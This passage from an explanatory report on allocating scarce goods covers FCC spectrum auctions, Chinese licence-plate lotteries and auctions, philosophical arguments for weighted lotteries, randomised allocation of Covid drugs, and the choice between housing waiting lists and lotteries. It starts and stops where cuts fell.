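2. Bidding opens on all the licences together. In each round, firms bid for any licences they want, and a new bid must beat the current highest by a set amount.
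3. After each round the FCC publishes the highest bid on every licence. Firms can then switch to cheaper licences or add to a package. A firm that bids for too little loses some of its right to bid later, so it can't hide its interest until the end.
4. The sale closes on all the licences at once, when a round passes without a new bid.

The phone company can now watch both prices. If the south passes 70 while the north is still at 25, the company can stop without a loss. But it could still end up with half a network, because the northern firm may drop out at 45 before the south's price has risen far. Some later auctions deal with this by accepting bids for a package, so a firm wins everything in it or nothing.

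The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million in five days. By January 1997, winning bids for licences for the next generation of mobile phones had reached $20.3 billion. Bazelon and colleagues concluded that firms had assembled licences that worked well together, but thought it was too early to judge the effect on competition.

A common objection to auctions was that phone companies would pass the cost of their licences on to customers. Economic theory predicts that they won't, because a payment already made doesn't change what customers are willing to pay or what rivals charge. Kwerel tested this with cellular licences that the first owners had received free and later sold. Average phone prices over the three years after a sale were 12 per cent lower than over the three years before, while prices in markets without a sale fell by 10 per cent. The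 comparison is small, but it gives no sign that buyers raised prices to recover what they had paid.

### Buying back television channels

By the 2010s, television stations held many of the frequencies that phone companies wanted. In the incentive auction of 2016–17, the FCC bought back some of these frequencies and resold them.

The FCC began by offering each station a high price to give up its channel, then lowered the offers round by round. A station that refused an offer could stay on the air, though the FCC might move it to another channel. Software checked whether the stations staying on the air could all fit into a smaller band without interfering with each other. Once there was no room left in that band for a station, its price stopped falling, and the FCC had to pay it that amount if the sale went through. An owner with only one station did best by accepting offers until they fell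 below what the channel was worth to it.

Phone companies then bid for the cleared frequencies. If their bids didn't cover the payments to stations and the other costs, the FCC tried again with less spectrum. The stations wanted $86.4 billion for the first target of 126 megahertz, but phone companies offered about $23 billion. The fourth attempt succeeded with 84 megahertz. Phone companies bid $19.8 billion, 175 stations received about $10 billion, and more than $7 billion went towards reducing the federal deficit.

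Investors who owned several stations could keep one out of the sale, making the others harder to replace and raising the price the FCC paid for them. Doraszelski, Seim, Sinkinson and Wang later estimated that this tactic could have added substantially to the cost.

### Defaults, collusion and idle licences

An auction can pick the wrong winner if bidders don't have to pay promptly. In 1995–96 the FCC auctioned 493 mobile licences reserved for small firms and firms owned by women or minorities. Winners could pay over ten years at low interest, with no principal due for the first six. They bid $1.35 per megahertz per person covered, compared with 51 cents in an earlier sale open to large companies. Two bidders defaulted almost at once. The second-largest winner, Pocket Communications, filed for bankruptcy owing $1.3 billion, and the largest, NextWave, followed in 1998. By the time the Supreme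 Court ruled in 2003 that the FCC couldn't cancel NextWave's licences for non-payment, valuable spectrum had lain idle for years.

The terms are now much stricter. Under the rules in the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026), winners pay 20 per cent within about two weeks and the rest two weeks later. If a winner defaults and the licence is resold for less than its bid, it owes the difference. It also owes 20 per cent of the bid or the resale price, whichever is lower. For example, a firm that defaults on a $100 million bid for a licence that later sells for $70 million owes $30 million plus $14 million.

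These penalties don't put the spectrum to use. In the original AWS-3 auction of 2014–15, two companies backed by the satellite broadcaster Dish Network claimed small-business discounts. When the FCC refused them, the companies gave up many of the licences they had won. According to Inside Towers' *AWS-3 Auction Concludes with All 200 Licenses Sold*, the licences left over from that auction lay unused for more than a decade. The delay was partly political, because the FCC's general power to hold auctions lapsed in 2023 and Congress had to authorise this resale separately.

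The FCC finally sold all 200 licences in June 2026. Its *Auction 113* (2026) data list 17 qualified bidders, seven winners, 72 rounds and net proceeds of $3.57 billion. Up to $3.3 billion of that will repay borrowing for other federal programmes, including replacing network equipment that the government considers a security risk. Figures in Telecompetitor's *FCC Announces Winners of Its Recent Spectrum Auction* show that Verizon bid $3.16 billion for 82 licences, and that Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T together won 194 of the 200.

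This result may mean that the largest companies can make the best use of the spectrum. But a large company may also bid high to keep a competitor out, because it earns more when customers have fewer alternatives. Regulators can limit how much spectrum one company may hold, or reserve some for newcomers.

An auction with too few bidders can also bring a low price. The economist Paul Klemperer describes a Swiss auction in 2000 in which only four bidders remained for four licences. The government received about €20 per resident, compared with about €650 in Britain that year.

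Bidders can also collude without meeting. Klemperer reports that in an American sale of 1996–97, the phone company US West was competing with a smaller firm, McLeod, for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. US West then outbid McLeod on two licences in Iowa with bids that ended in the Rochester licence's number, $313,378 and $62,378. McLeod understood the signal and withdrew from Rochester. The FCC now forbids applicants to share bids or strategies from the application deadline until the first payment is due, but bidders can still signal through public bids unless the auctioneer restricts the amounts or hides who made them.

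The next large sale is the upper C-band, frequencies that satellite companies use now. The FCC's rule *Upper C-Band (3.98-4.2 GHz)* (2026) makes 160 megahertz available, and Congress has required an auction of at least 100 megahertz by 4 July 2027. According to LexBlog's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Auction Framework, Seeks Comment on Bidding Procedures* (2026), bidding was due to start on 27 April 2027, as of July 2026. Winners can't begin service until December 2030 in the 75 largest markets and July 2031 elsewhere.

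To discourage companies from leaving spectrum unused, the FCC will automatically end a licence if its holder misses the second deadline for building a network. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order* (2026), it chose not to set a pre-auction limit on how much spectrum one company could hold. The rules therefore guard against unused spectrum more firmly than against concentrated ownership.

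### Car licence plates in Beijing and Shanghai

Two Chinese cities limit the number of new cars by limiting licence plates, and one of them, Shanghai, has auctioned its plates since 1986. Under the online system it introduced in 2008, bidders make an initial offer in the first hour and can revise it twice in the last half hour, but only to within 300 yuan of the lowest winning bid at that moment. Winners pay what they bid. The average price rose from about 23,000 yuan in early 2008 to 69,000 at the end of 2012. The money supports roads and public transport.

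Beijing began a free monthly lottery for license plates in January 2011, with about 20,000 plates in each draw. Residents could enter, as could outsiders who had paid income tax there for five years. Winners had six months to register a car and couldn't transfer the plate. About one entrant in ten won in the first draw. *The Welfare Cost of Beijing's Lottery Policy*, by Qin, Quan and colleagues, reports that by the end of 2019, 3.34 million people were competing for about 6,000 plates a month, and fewer than one in 500 won.

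Li (2018), in *Better Lucky Than Rich?*, estimated that Beijing's license plate lottery caused a welfare loss of 30 billion yuan, nearly $5 billion, in 2012 alone. An auction would have raised almost 20 billion yuan for the city. Because nobody bids in a lottery, Li inferred what a plate was worth from surveys of buyers' incomes and car sales in Beijing, Shanghai and two nearby cities without limits. The method predicted a Shanghai price of 53,020 yuan in 2012, close to the actual lowest winning bid of 52,800.

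The comparison had to be calculated because an auction might have been worse than the lottery. People who would pay more for a plate tend to buy cars that use more fuel and drive further, which adds to congestion and pollution. Li (2014) describes both effects in an earlier version of *Better Lucky Than Rich?*, which gives a somewhat larger total loss than the published article.

| Beijing, 2012 (billion yuan) | Lottery | Auction |
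|---|---|---|
| Most that the recipients would have paid for their plates | 5.4 | 48.4 |
| Congestion, pollution and other harm over 15 years | 33.0 | 40.2 |
| Net benefit | −27.6 | 8.1 |
| Revenue for the city | 0 | 21 |

The lottery avoided 7 billion yuan of harm, but drivers lost out on 43 billion yuan in value. Both methods would have done better with fewer cars. Li estimated that the best quota was about half the actual one.

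These figures count a yuan as equally valuable to everyone, although Li found that differences in income explained most of the variation in what people in Beijing would pay. In 2012, households earning over 144,000 yuan made up about 4 per cent of Beijing's households but more than 20 per cent of new-car buyers, even with the lottery. An auction would have given them a larger share of the plates. If an extra yuan matters much less to them than to others, the welfare loss from the lottery is smaller than 30 billion yuan and could disappear.

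The revenue could make an auction the better choice again. Divided equally among Beijing's roughly seven million households, 21 billion yuan comes to 3,000 yuan each. The extra congestion and pollution would cost each household about 1,000 yuan, leaving 2,000, while the plates that Beijing gave away were worth only about 770 yuan per household on average. Most families without a car would therefore probably gain from an auction if the city shared out the money, but they could lose if it spent the money on something that didn't help them.

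Qin and colleagues checked the estimate by asking 937 lottery entrants what they would bid. They put the gain from switching to an auction at about 32 billion yuan, although one passage in the paper gives 20 billion. The similar totals are weaker support for Li than they seem, because the losing entrants in the survey offered only 10,000 yuan on average, while Li's 2012 average was 53,200 among households willing to pay anything. People answering a hypothetical question also don't have to pay what they bid.

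Li assumed that illegal trading of plates was rare, because the registered owner remains liable for accidents and fines. But Daljord, Hu and colleagues, writing for VoxChina, describe websites and dealers that arranged plate rentals. The average price of new cars sold jumped by about 20 per cent in Beijing after the lottery began, but not in two nearby cities, which suggests that many plates reached richer drivers. If so, Li overstated how badly the plates were finally allocated, but some of the gain from trading went to brokers and corrupt officials.

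The free lottery also led people to enter early, as had happened with American phone licences. Liu, Li and Shen (2020), in *The Dynamic Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, estimate that Beijing households entered on average at least four years before they would have sought a car without the limit. Entering cost nothing and the odds were getting worse, so households had little reason to wait until they needed a car. Timing effects account for more than half of the welfare loss in their model.

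Several cities have since combined the two methods. Tianjin, for example, began auctioning 44 per cent of its licence plates in 2014 and giving out the rest by lottery. In a 2013 survey of 800 Beijing residents, nearly 70 per cent wanted the lottery changed. Of those, 41.5 per cent preferred a mix of lottery and auction, and only 7.7 per cent preferred a pure auction.

### From phone companies to families

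The success of spectrum auctions is weak evidence for auctioning flats. A phone company bids according to the profit it expects and can raise money from investors if its plan is good, but a family can't borrow against how much a flat would improve its life. Congress doubted that small firms could raise enough money, so it asked the FCC to help them. The gap between rich and poor families is harder to close with a discount than the gap between large and small firms.

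The revenue from auctioning homes also needs to be used differently from spectrum revenue. Spectrum belongs to the public, and nobody feels obliged to compensate the companies that lose the bidding. When a city auctions flats, the losers include the people it most wants to help. An AI administrator that charges for homes therefore needs a rule for returning the money to those people, and it should set that rule before the sale, when the money is not yet available for other budgets.

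Some of the practical lessons carry over. If entry is free and the prize is valuable, people will apply before they need it or to resell it, so an administrator should check eligibility and require winners to use what they get. Requiring long written applications is a poor way to limit the number of applicants, because application mills met the FCC's paperwork requirements with photocopies, and a language model can write a different convincing letter for every applicant.

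Like the phone company, families can need two things together. A flat in the north may be of little use to a parent whose only nursery place is in the south. If separate offices run the two lists, the parent must accept one offer before knowing the other. An administrator that runs both lists could let families apply for a flat and a nearby nursery place as a package, and offer the two only when both are available.

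## When is drawing lots fairer than picking the strongest claim?

American regulators raffled phone licences to save time, and Beijing raffled licence plates instead of selling them, but philosophers defend lotteries because they are fair. If several people have a good claim to something only one can have, a draw may treat them better than any other method. This is easy to accept when the claims are equal, but harder when one is stronger, because the administrator could simply choose the person with the strongest claim.

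### Broome's argument

The philosopher John Broome developed an influential argument for lotteries in *Selecting people randomly* (1984) and *Fairness* (1990). It rests on the idea of a *claim*, which is a reason to give someone a good because you owe it to them. A sick patient has a claim to treatment. If curing her would also improve the hospital's reputation, that is another reason to treat her, but it isn't part of her claim. Claims can come from need, rights or a debt of gratitude.

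The argument has four steps:

1. Fairness requires an administrator to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. People with equal claims should get equal amounts, and someone with a weaker claim should get less but not nothing.
2. Some goods can't be split. Half a kidney is no use to anyone.
3. The only way to give people equal amounts of such a good is to give it to nobody, which wastes it.
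4. The administrator can still divide the *chance* of getting the good. A draw treats people with equal claims equally in one respect, even though one of them ends up with everything.

A lottery is therefore only second best. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome considers it less fair than giving the good to nobody, but fairer than giving it directly to one person. The hospital must also weigh fairness against other values. Wasting a kidney does so much harm that the hospital should accept some unfairness and give the kidney to someone.

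Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug. Nora's claim to it has a strength of 2 and Omar's has a strength of 1. If they were sharing three kilos of grain, Nora would get two and Omar one. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, sets out how the same formula applies to chances:

chance of winning = strength of the person's claim ÷ total strength of all the claims.

| Rule | Nora's chance | Omar's chance | Average strength of the winning claim |
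|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the strongest claim | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Equal lottery | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Weighted lottery | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 |

If the administrator picks the strongest claim, Omar has no chance of getting the dose, even though he also has a claim to it. An equal lottery gives him the same chance as Nora, whose claim is stronger. A weighted lottery avoids both faults by giving Nora the better chance, but Omar still gets the dose one time in three despite his weaker claim.

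Weighted lotteries get more complicated when there are several doses. Suppose a hospital has two doses for three patients, whose claims have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. It draws one winner, with chances weighted by the strength of their claims, then removes that person and draws again. The patients' overall chances are 85, 73 and 42 per cent, which are proportionally much closer together than their claims. An administrator should therefore work out the final chances before setting the weights.

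### Three objections

Brad Hooker objects that a lottery may pass over a much greater need. In his example, two people need the same medicine. Without it, one will die and the other will lose a little finger. If a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger, Broome's formula gives the second person roughly one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine. Hooker sees no reason to take even that risk with the first person's life.

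Piller agrees that the dying person should get the medicine, but thinks Broome can agree too. Leaving someone out of the draw is unfair to that person, but letting a much weaker claim win is unfair to the person with the stronger one. If the weighted chances are 51 and 49 per cent, excluding the weaker claimant denies them a 49 per cent chance in order to avoid a trivial mistake. If the chances are 90 and 10 per cent, it denies them only a 10 per cent chance and avoids a serious mistake. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only when claims are similar, and Broome himself recommended lotteries for claims that are "equal or roughly equal".

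The case for a lottery weakens as the gap between the claims grows. If each claimant's chance of winning matches the strength of their claim, the expected loss from drawing lots is roughly the chance that the weaker claim wins multiplied by the gap between the claims. At 51 to 49, this is 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01, far less than the 0.49 chance of winning that the weaker claimant would be denied if the stronger claim were picked automatically. At 90 to 10, it is 0.10 × 0.80, or 0.08, close to the 0.10 chance the weaker claimant would be denied. If serious mistakes deserve extra weight, there is no longer a case for a lottery at 90 to 10.

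Peter Stone disagrees with Broome and holds that the stronger claim should win however small the gap. Broome replies that if two equally needy people should each have a 50 per cent chance, a tiny drop in one person's need can hardly reduce that person's chance to zero. This is a good reason to hold a lottery for near-ties. But an administrator that stops using lotteries once the gap reaches a certain size will create a similar, though smaller, sudden drop in the weaker claimant's chance at that point.

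Even a fair draw can be the wrong choice. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five. He still thinks you should save the five without tossing a coin, because the extra lives matter more than the unfairness.

Another objection is that a lost chance satisfies nothing. If Omar loses the draw, he has no drug, just as if the hospital had given it directly to Nora. Tim Henning makes this objection to Broome, who described a chance as a "surrogate satisfaction" of a claim. Piller replies that Henning has misread the phrase. On Piller's reading, the draw partly satisfies the requirement to treat people fairly, but leaves Omar's claim to the drug unsatisfied. Omar can still complain that he is untreated, but not that the hospital ignored him. This reply will persuade only people who think that how an administrator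 chooses matters in itself, apart from who gets the good.

Equal treatment is not enough to make a procedure fair. Piller imagines a teacher who marks essays by rolling dice. The teacher treats every student alike but still wrongs them all, because students have a claim to have their work read. An administrator that drew lots to avoid reading applications would wrong its applicants in the same way.

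James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that nobody can measure claims finely enough to set the weights in a lottery. Losing an arm is worse than losing a finger, but it is hard to say how many times worse. Sharadin answers that a lottery needs only the relative strength of claims, which is sometimes clear. He adds that dividing grain in proportion to people's claims raises the same difficulty, yet even some of Broome's critics accept that rule. Piller suggests choosing a range, such as 75 to 98 per cent for the person who might lose an arm, and drawing the winning chance from within it. If every number in the range is equally likely, this is the same as giving that person a fixed 86.5 per cent chance.

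The objection favours picking the strongest claim, which requires only a ranking. But exact weights matter least when claims are nearly equal, which is also when a lottery is easiest to defend. If officials know only that one claim is between 0 and 10 per cent stronger than another, a lottery weighted by strength should give the stronger claimant a chance of between 50 and 52.4 per cent, so an equal lottery is close enough.

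### When a queue is fairer

Hersch and Rowe, in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks*, argue that when the remaining applicants have equal claims, the choice between a lottery and a queue depends on whether everyone will eventually get the good. In lasting *scarcity*, some people never will, so the administrator can only distribute chances of getting it. In a *bottleneck*, there will eventually be enough for everyone, so the administrator has to distribute waiting time.

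Rafting trips through the Grand Canyon are scarce. The National Park Service allows 503 non-commercial trips a year and received more than 20,000 applications in 2015, so it could not grant most of them. A supermarket checkout is a bottleneck rather than a case of scarcity, because everyone in line will eventually get to pay.

Repeated lotteries make waiting times very unequal when people have to wait for goods to become available. Suppose 12 people are always waiting for a flat, and each month one flat becomes free and one new applicant arrives. In a queue, everyone gets a flat in the twelfth monthly allocation after they join. If the city instead draws a name each month, the average wait is the same, but one newcomer in 12 wins in their first draw and about one in eight is still waiting after two years.

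Queues have different problems when scarcity lasts. People may wait for years and get nothing. It may also be unclear who came first. The first in line for a hospital bed could be the first person to fall ill, to arrive or to receive a diagnosis. Being early also often depends on luck or money. Hersch and Rowe describe a nursery that announced its holiday places by email and gave them to the first parents who replied, which favoured those who worked at a computer.

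If everyone starts wanting the good at the same moment, as happened with Covid vaccines, nobody has a better claim to be first, even in a bottleneck. Hersch and Rowe recommend drawing lots for places in the queue. If there are also too few units, they suggest one lottery to decide who gets the good and, when demand began all at once, another to decide when. The administrator can do both with a single draw that puts everyone in random order. With ten units and 20 people, the first ten people get one each, in that order, and the other ten know at once that they should look elsewhere.

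The administrator has to forecast supply to know whether it faces a bottleneck or lasting scarcity, and the answer can change. A housing list, for example, may be only a bottleneck in a town that is building quickly. If waiting harms some people much more than others, their claims are no longer equal, and neither a plain queue nor an equal lottery will be fair.

### When software scores the claims

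*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that when software scores applicants, the uncertainty of the scores is another reason to draw lots. A model may rank Nora above Omar only because of which past cases happened to be in its training data. Always choosing the higher score treats that ranking as certain.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lottery. If Nora's score is slightly higher, choosing her is still more likely than a lottery to satisfy the stronger claim. The case for a lottery also depends on Broome's idea that people with nearly equal claims should each have a chance.

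The other reason to draw lots is that many institutions may use the same model and reject the same people. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60 per cent of America's 100 largest companies use one supplier, HireVue, for automated hiring tools. Suppose four employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they all follow one ranking, the same 75 per cent will get no interview anywhere. If each holds its own equal lottery, only about 32 per cent (0.75⁴) will get none. Early decisions can also affect later ones. For example, a hospital may choose patients by life expectancy, which is higher for people who had better access to medical care in the past.

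To answer Hooker's objection, Jain and colleagues propose a lottery only for people near the cutoff. If 200 people apply for 50 places, the 25 with the highest scores get places directly. The next 50 enter a weighted draw for the other 25 places, and the rest get nothing. In simulations of a rule like this with three or more institutions, the share of people rejected by every institution fell by more than 20 per cent, while the average quality of those selected fell by about 2 per cent.

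They also tested the idea on Swiss records from 2003, covering 78,294 unemployed people who had not received help such as job training. The aim was to give places to people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year, as 44 per cent of this group did. When places went to the quarter ranked highest by the models, 63.3 per cent of those chosen did stay out of work that long, compared with about 44 per cent under an equal lottery for everyone. Raffling half the places near the cutoff lowered the 63.3 per cent by only 0.8 percentage points. The drop is small because the draw affects only people whose risks the model can barely distinguish.

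Scores farther from the cutoff can be more uncertain than those near it, so Jain and colleagues tried another method. They trained 11 versions of a model, each on a random half of the training data. People whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter got a place, and the others entered a draw with weights based on how many versions had ranked them there. For one type of model, this put 32 per cent of the places into the draw but lowered accuracy only from 64.3 to 64.1 per cent. A draw of the same size near the cutoff lowered it to 63.7 per cent.

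This method detects disagreement between versions but misses errors they share. If the records understate the needs of migrants, for example, all 11 versions may rank migrants too low, and a draw based on those rankings will repeat the mistake. A lottery can only spread such errors more evenly, but checking applicants directly could correct some of them.

Jain and colleagues don't want lotteries for every decision. A criminal court, for example, has to judge each defendant on the evidence, because defendants aren't competing for a limited number of acquittals.

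### Lotteries for Covid drugs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recommended choosing at random among patients with similar prognoses, according to *Lottery or Triage?*. Many places used simpler methods. Florida and Tennessee, for instance, supplied the antiviral remdesivir on request, according to *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation*.

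Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh helped design a weighted lottery for remdesivir, which ran from May to July 2020. It raised the chances of essential workers and people from the most disadvantaged areas by 25 per cent, and halved the chances of people who would probably die within a year from another condition. RT Magazine reported that 23 sites used the lottery and that it distributed the drug more equitably.

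These weights include reasons that are not claims in Broome's sense. A nurse's work may be a good reason to treat her sooner, but if the reason is that other patients need her, the hospital owes it to them rather than to her. Broome would count the benefit to those patients separately when deciding whether it outweighs fairness.

*Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) reports more detailed results from a later lottery. In December 2021 the Pittsburgh health system expected 450 courses of an antibody treatment that helped prevent Covid in people with weak immune systems, but more than 200,000 patients might have qualified. Doctors first narrowed the pool to the 10,834 with the weakest immunity, then held a draw among them. The health system picked the strongest claims first and used chance only among people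 with similar medical needs.

The 1,800 people from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods had two entries each, and everyone else in the pool had one. The designers said they added the second entry because these people were more likely to catch and spread the virus and often belonged to groups with higher death rates. State guidelines didn't allow the lottery to use race directly. Staff searched medical records for eligible patients, so nobody had to apply. Two members of the team watched the draw.

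An equal lottery would have given each person a 4.2 per cent chance of winning a course. With the extra entries, 7.3 per cent of people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods and 3.5 per cent of the others won one, though far fewer people received a course than won one.

| Group | People in the draw | Won a course | Received it | Winners who received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged neighbourhoods | 1,800 | 131 | 36 | 27.5% |
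| Other neighbourhoods | 9,034 | 319 | 89 | 27.9% |
| Black patients | 767 | 41 | 3 | 7.3% |
| White patients | 9,822 | 402 | 118 | 29.4% |

The health system repeated the draw about every two weeks as new supplies arrived. By February 2022 it had enough to end the lottery, and everyone in the pool eventually got an offer. The shortage turned out to be temporary, so the draws had decided only who waited. Drawing lots for the order made sense because patients needed the drug before the first delivery arrived. But with repeated draws, a newly diagnosed patient could get the drug before someone who had lost several times. A single draw for places in line, with new patients joining at the end, would have prevented this.

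The weights did help people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, who were twice as likely as others to receive the drug. Black patients fared much worse, although the numbers are small. They won 41 courses, compared with about 32 in a simulated equal lottery, but only three received one. Staff were less likely to reach Black winners by phone, and those they reached were more likely to be no longer eligible and slightly more likely to decline. Across all groups, many people who refused mentioned the cost of the injection appointment, which sometimes wasn't free even though the drug was. McCreary and colleagues also suspect that some patients were wary because the call came from a stranger rather than their own doctor.

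## Should scarce housing go by waiting list or by lottery?

Pittsburgh's drug lottery ended after about two months because supply caught up with demand. The supply of subsidised housing seldom does, so the choice between a waiting list and a lottery can determine for years who gets a home.

American housing programmes use both waiting lists and lotteries. The housing authority in Providence, Rhode Island, keeps one central list. A family that reaches the top gets an offer in the development with the most vacancies, and if it refuses, it goes back to the bottom. Authorities across the country have similar rules, according to INFORMS's *How should affordable housing be allocated?* (2019), an article by Nick Arnosti and Peng Shi.

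A city can instead hold a single lottery for many buildings and let applicants choose flats in the order drawn. In Chicago, so many people wanted to join the waiting list that the city held a lottery for places on it (Leshno 2022, *Dynamic Matching in Overloaded Waiting Lists*). Even then, the median applicant on the list dropped out without getting a home.

New York runs a separate lottery for each new building, and people can enter as many as they like. According to *Housing Connect Case Study* (2026) by NYHC, a local housing policy group, entry stays open for 60 days, the system puts the applications in random order, and staff then check eligibility in batches of about 100. Ahmed Tigani told a council hearing that there were about 6 million applications for about 10,000 flats in 2024, as reported in citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion on affordable housing application volume and borough distribution*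 (2025). That is about 600 applications per flat, although many people apply more than once.

In Pittsburgh many winners never received the drug, and the gap between being selected and receiving the good is wider in New York's housing lotteries. NYHC (2026) followed one building that drew about 70,000 applications. Staff took up 5,115 of them for review, about 38 for each of the 135 households that moved in. Amsterdam News' *Mamdani aims to speed up NYC Housing Connect and housing courts* (2026) reports a New York University estimate that about 77 per cent of applicants are rejected. The Real Deal's *NYC housing lotteries frustrate apartment hunters, landlords* (2026) reports that the typical wait for approval fell by 34 days between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years but was still 142 days.

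### Paying with time

Economists have long compared a queue to a price. In 1971, Donald Nichols, Eugene Smolensky and Nicolaus Tideman wrote about using waiting time to sort the users of public services. In 1974, Yoram Barzel described how waiting rations a good whose money price is below the market price, as the line grows until enough people give up.

A, B, C and D from the section on prices have needs of 9, 7, 6 and 2, and each want one of two identical flats. This time the housing office gives the flats to the first two people in line, and each hour of waiting lowers a person's welfare by 1 unit. C will compete for a place as long as it takes less than six hours, so A and B have to arrive six hours early to be sure of beating C.

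The queue picks the two neediest people, A and B, whose needs total 16. But they spent 12 hours queuing between them, which leaves a net benefit of 4. A free lottery would give a net benefit of 12 on average. If everyone had the same income, an auction would have picked the same two people at a price of £6 each, and the city could have handed back the £12, which it can't do with hours spent queuing.

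A queue does better than a lottery when a few people need the good far more than everyone else. If four applicants with needs of 9, 7, 1 and 1 compete for two homes, a one-hour wait is enough to deter the two with the least need. The queue's net benefit is then 14, compared with 9 for a lottery. In general, the queue wins if the winners' average need exceeds the neediest loser's need by more than the average need of all applicants.

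These sums assume that everyone's time is equally valuable. If A has small children and loses 2 units for each hour of waiting, A will give up after four and a half hours, and the flats will go to B and C. A queue can also favour the poor, because people with little money are sometimes more willing to wait.

Waiting at home for a housing offer is a different burden from standing in line. *Screening with Tolls and Damages* (Tokarski, 2025) separates *tolls*, which burden a person equally however much they value the good, from *damages*, which make the good itself worth less. Six hours in line is a toll, while a six-month delay is a damage. The delay harms a family in a hostel more than a family with a decent rented flat, so it falls hardest on the people a city most wants to help.

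Tokarski proves that tolls always do better than damages when there is only one kind of good. In the first example, the six-hour line leaves A with a gain of 3 and B with a gain of 1. Suppose the office instead asks for three hours of paperwork and then imposes a delay that halves the value of a flat. C still has nothing to gain from applying, but A now gains only 1.5 and B only 0.5.

The result applies less neatly to housing, because when one family waits longer for a flat, another moves in sooner. In Leshno's model of an overloaded list, where somebody is always ready to take the next flat, total waiting time is the same however the administrator allocates the flats, since each flat ends one family's wait. The administrator can still improve how well the flats suit the people who get them.

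A waiting list that is free to join also does little to select for need. A, B, C and D would all sign up, and the list would then shrink as people dropped out. Some would have found somewhere better, but others might have moved and missed the letter.

An administrator can sometimes shorten a queue by advising people whether to join it. Anunrojwong, Iyer and Manshadi (2020), in *Information Design for Congested Social Services*, modelled a service where some people have an alternative and others don't. If the provider publishes the exact length of the queue, people with an alternative join whenever they can tolerate the wait, ignoring the delay they cause for everyone behind them. The provider can instead tell each arrival only "join" or "look elsewhere", depending on the queue's length. It doesn't need to know who is needy, because people without an alternative join regardless of the advice.

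When the users are a mixture of the two groups, this advice can leave both better off than full information would. In some cases it does as well as a rule that could identify the people with alternatives and turn them away. However, the model assumes that the service can keep up with new arrivals on average, which may be true of a clinic but isn't true of New York's housing lotteries.

### Why a list and a lottery can house the same people

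*Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation* (Arnosti and Shi, 2017) finds that the seemingly opposite methods used in Providence and New York lead to the same assignments in its model. Each family is equally choosy under both methods and has the same chance of getting a home.

The reason is that refusing an offer has the same consequence under both systems. A family that refuses a home in Providence returns to the bottom of a list that takes years to climb, and one that refuses in New York has to wait for the next lottery, where its odds are tiny. Families therefore accept homes that suit them badly, and they become less choosy as the shortage worsens. A family from the north of the city may take a flat in the south in the same week that a southern family takes one in the north.

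The single lottery for many buildings avoids much of this, because winners choose where to live. If applying costs almost nothing, Arnosti and Shi show that several other rules give the same result:

- a limit of one lottery per person
- a waiting list on which people can refuse offers without losing their place
- a budget of artificial money.

Arnosti and Shi, in *How (Not) to Allocate Affordable Housing*, add a rule that lets people save unused tickets, so that skipping one lottery improves their chances in a later one. Who lives where therefore depends less on whether the city uses a list or a lottery than on what people lose by holding out for a home that suits them.

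If a list and a lottery would house the same people, a city can choose between them on other grounds. A list spreads waiting more evenly, as the previous section showed. People may also trust it more. Tokarski notes that people sometimes suspect the draw in a housing lottery was faked, and that Whistler in Canada, which had used lotteries and points, chose a waiting list partly because people saw it as fair.

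Giving people more choice also leaves some of them worse off. In the earlier example, a north flat and a south flat each have one picky applicant who wants only that flat, and two flexible applicants would take either. Suppose the city holds a separate draw for each flat, in random order, and whoever wins the first draw drops out of the second.

| Applicant | Chance of a flat with unlimited entries | Chance with one entry each |
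|---|---|---|
| Can use only one of the flats | 39% | 50% |
| Would take either flat | 61% | 50% |

With unlimited entries, the flexible applicants enter both draws, and half their wins are for the flat they like less. If each applicant is allowed only one entry, they enter only for their favourite. When one of them prefers the north and the other the south, every winner then gets the flat they like best, but the flexible applicants win less often. Arnosti and Shi found that any system offering more choice risks lowering the chances of people who would live anywhere.

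That is a serious drawback if people are flexible because they have nowhere else to go. When many applicants have only a slight need, the administrator can't both match people to homes they like and reach those with the worst alternatives. Arnosti and Shi show that reaching the neediest adds more to total welfare if a few applicants are much worse off than the rest, while good matches add more if needs are more similar.

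Leshno recommends encouraging people on overloaded waiting lists to refuse homes that don't suit them. A refused flat goes straight to the next family, whose wait ends sooner if they want it. Many housing authorities instead penalise refusals.

Even without penalties, people sometimes accept the wrong flat because of unlucky timing. Suppose a flat in the north comes up every four months on average, and families who prefer the north will wait up to 12 months for one. If several southern flats come up in a row, families who refuse them start a queue for the north. The first expects to wait four months, the second eight and the third 12. The fourth family would wait 16, so it accepts a southern flat that somebody else wanted more.

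Leshno proposes drawing lots among families waiting for the same kind of home. If four families were in the pool and nobody else joined, each would expect to wait ten months, so the fourth would also choose to wait for a home in the north. This mix of list and lottery reduces bad matches, though a family may resent seeing someone who joined later get the next flat.

Processing refusals also adds delay in a city that already needs months to approve a tenant. The INFORMS article therefore recommends asking families in advance which buildings or neighbourhoods they would accept, as Toronto did.

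### Are the neediest applicants the least choosy?

Waldinger (2019), in *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design*, used five years of applications for public housing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to measure the conflict between giving applicants the housing they prefer and housing those most in need. Applicants first named up to three developments, then chose one after learning more about the waits. Waldinger inferred from these choices how much longer applicants would wait for a development they preferred.

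Half of the applicants would have taken any development over their existing situation, while 15 per cent would have accepted only three or fewer. Applicants willing to take any development had much lower incomes and worse alternatives. Waldinger then simulated what would happen if Cambridge stopped letting applicants choose their development.

| Cambridge public housing | With choice | Without choice |
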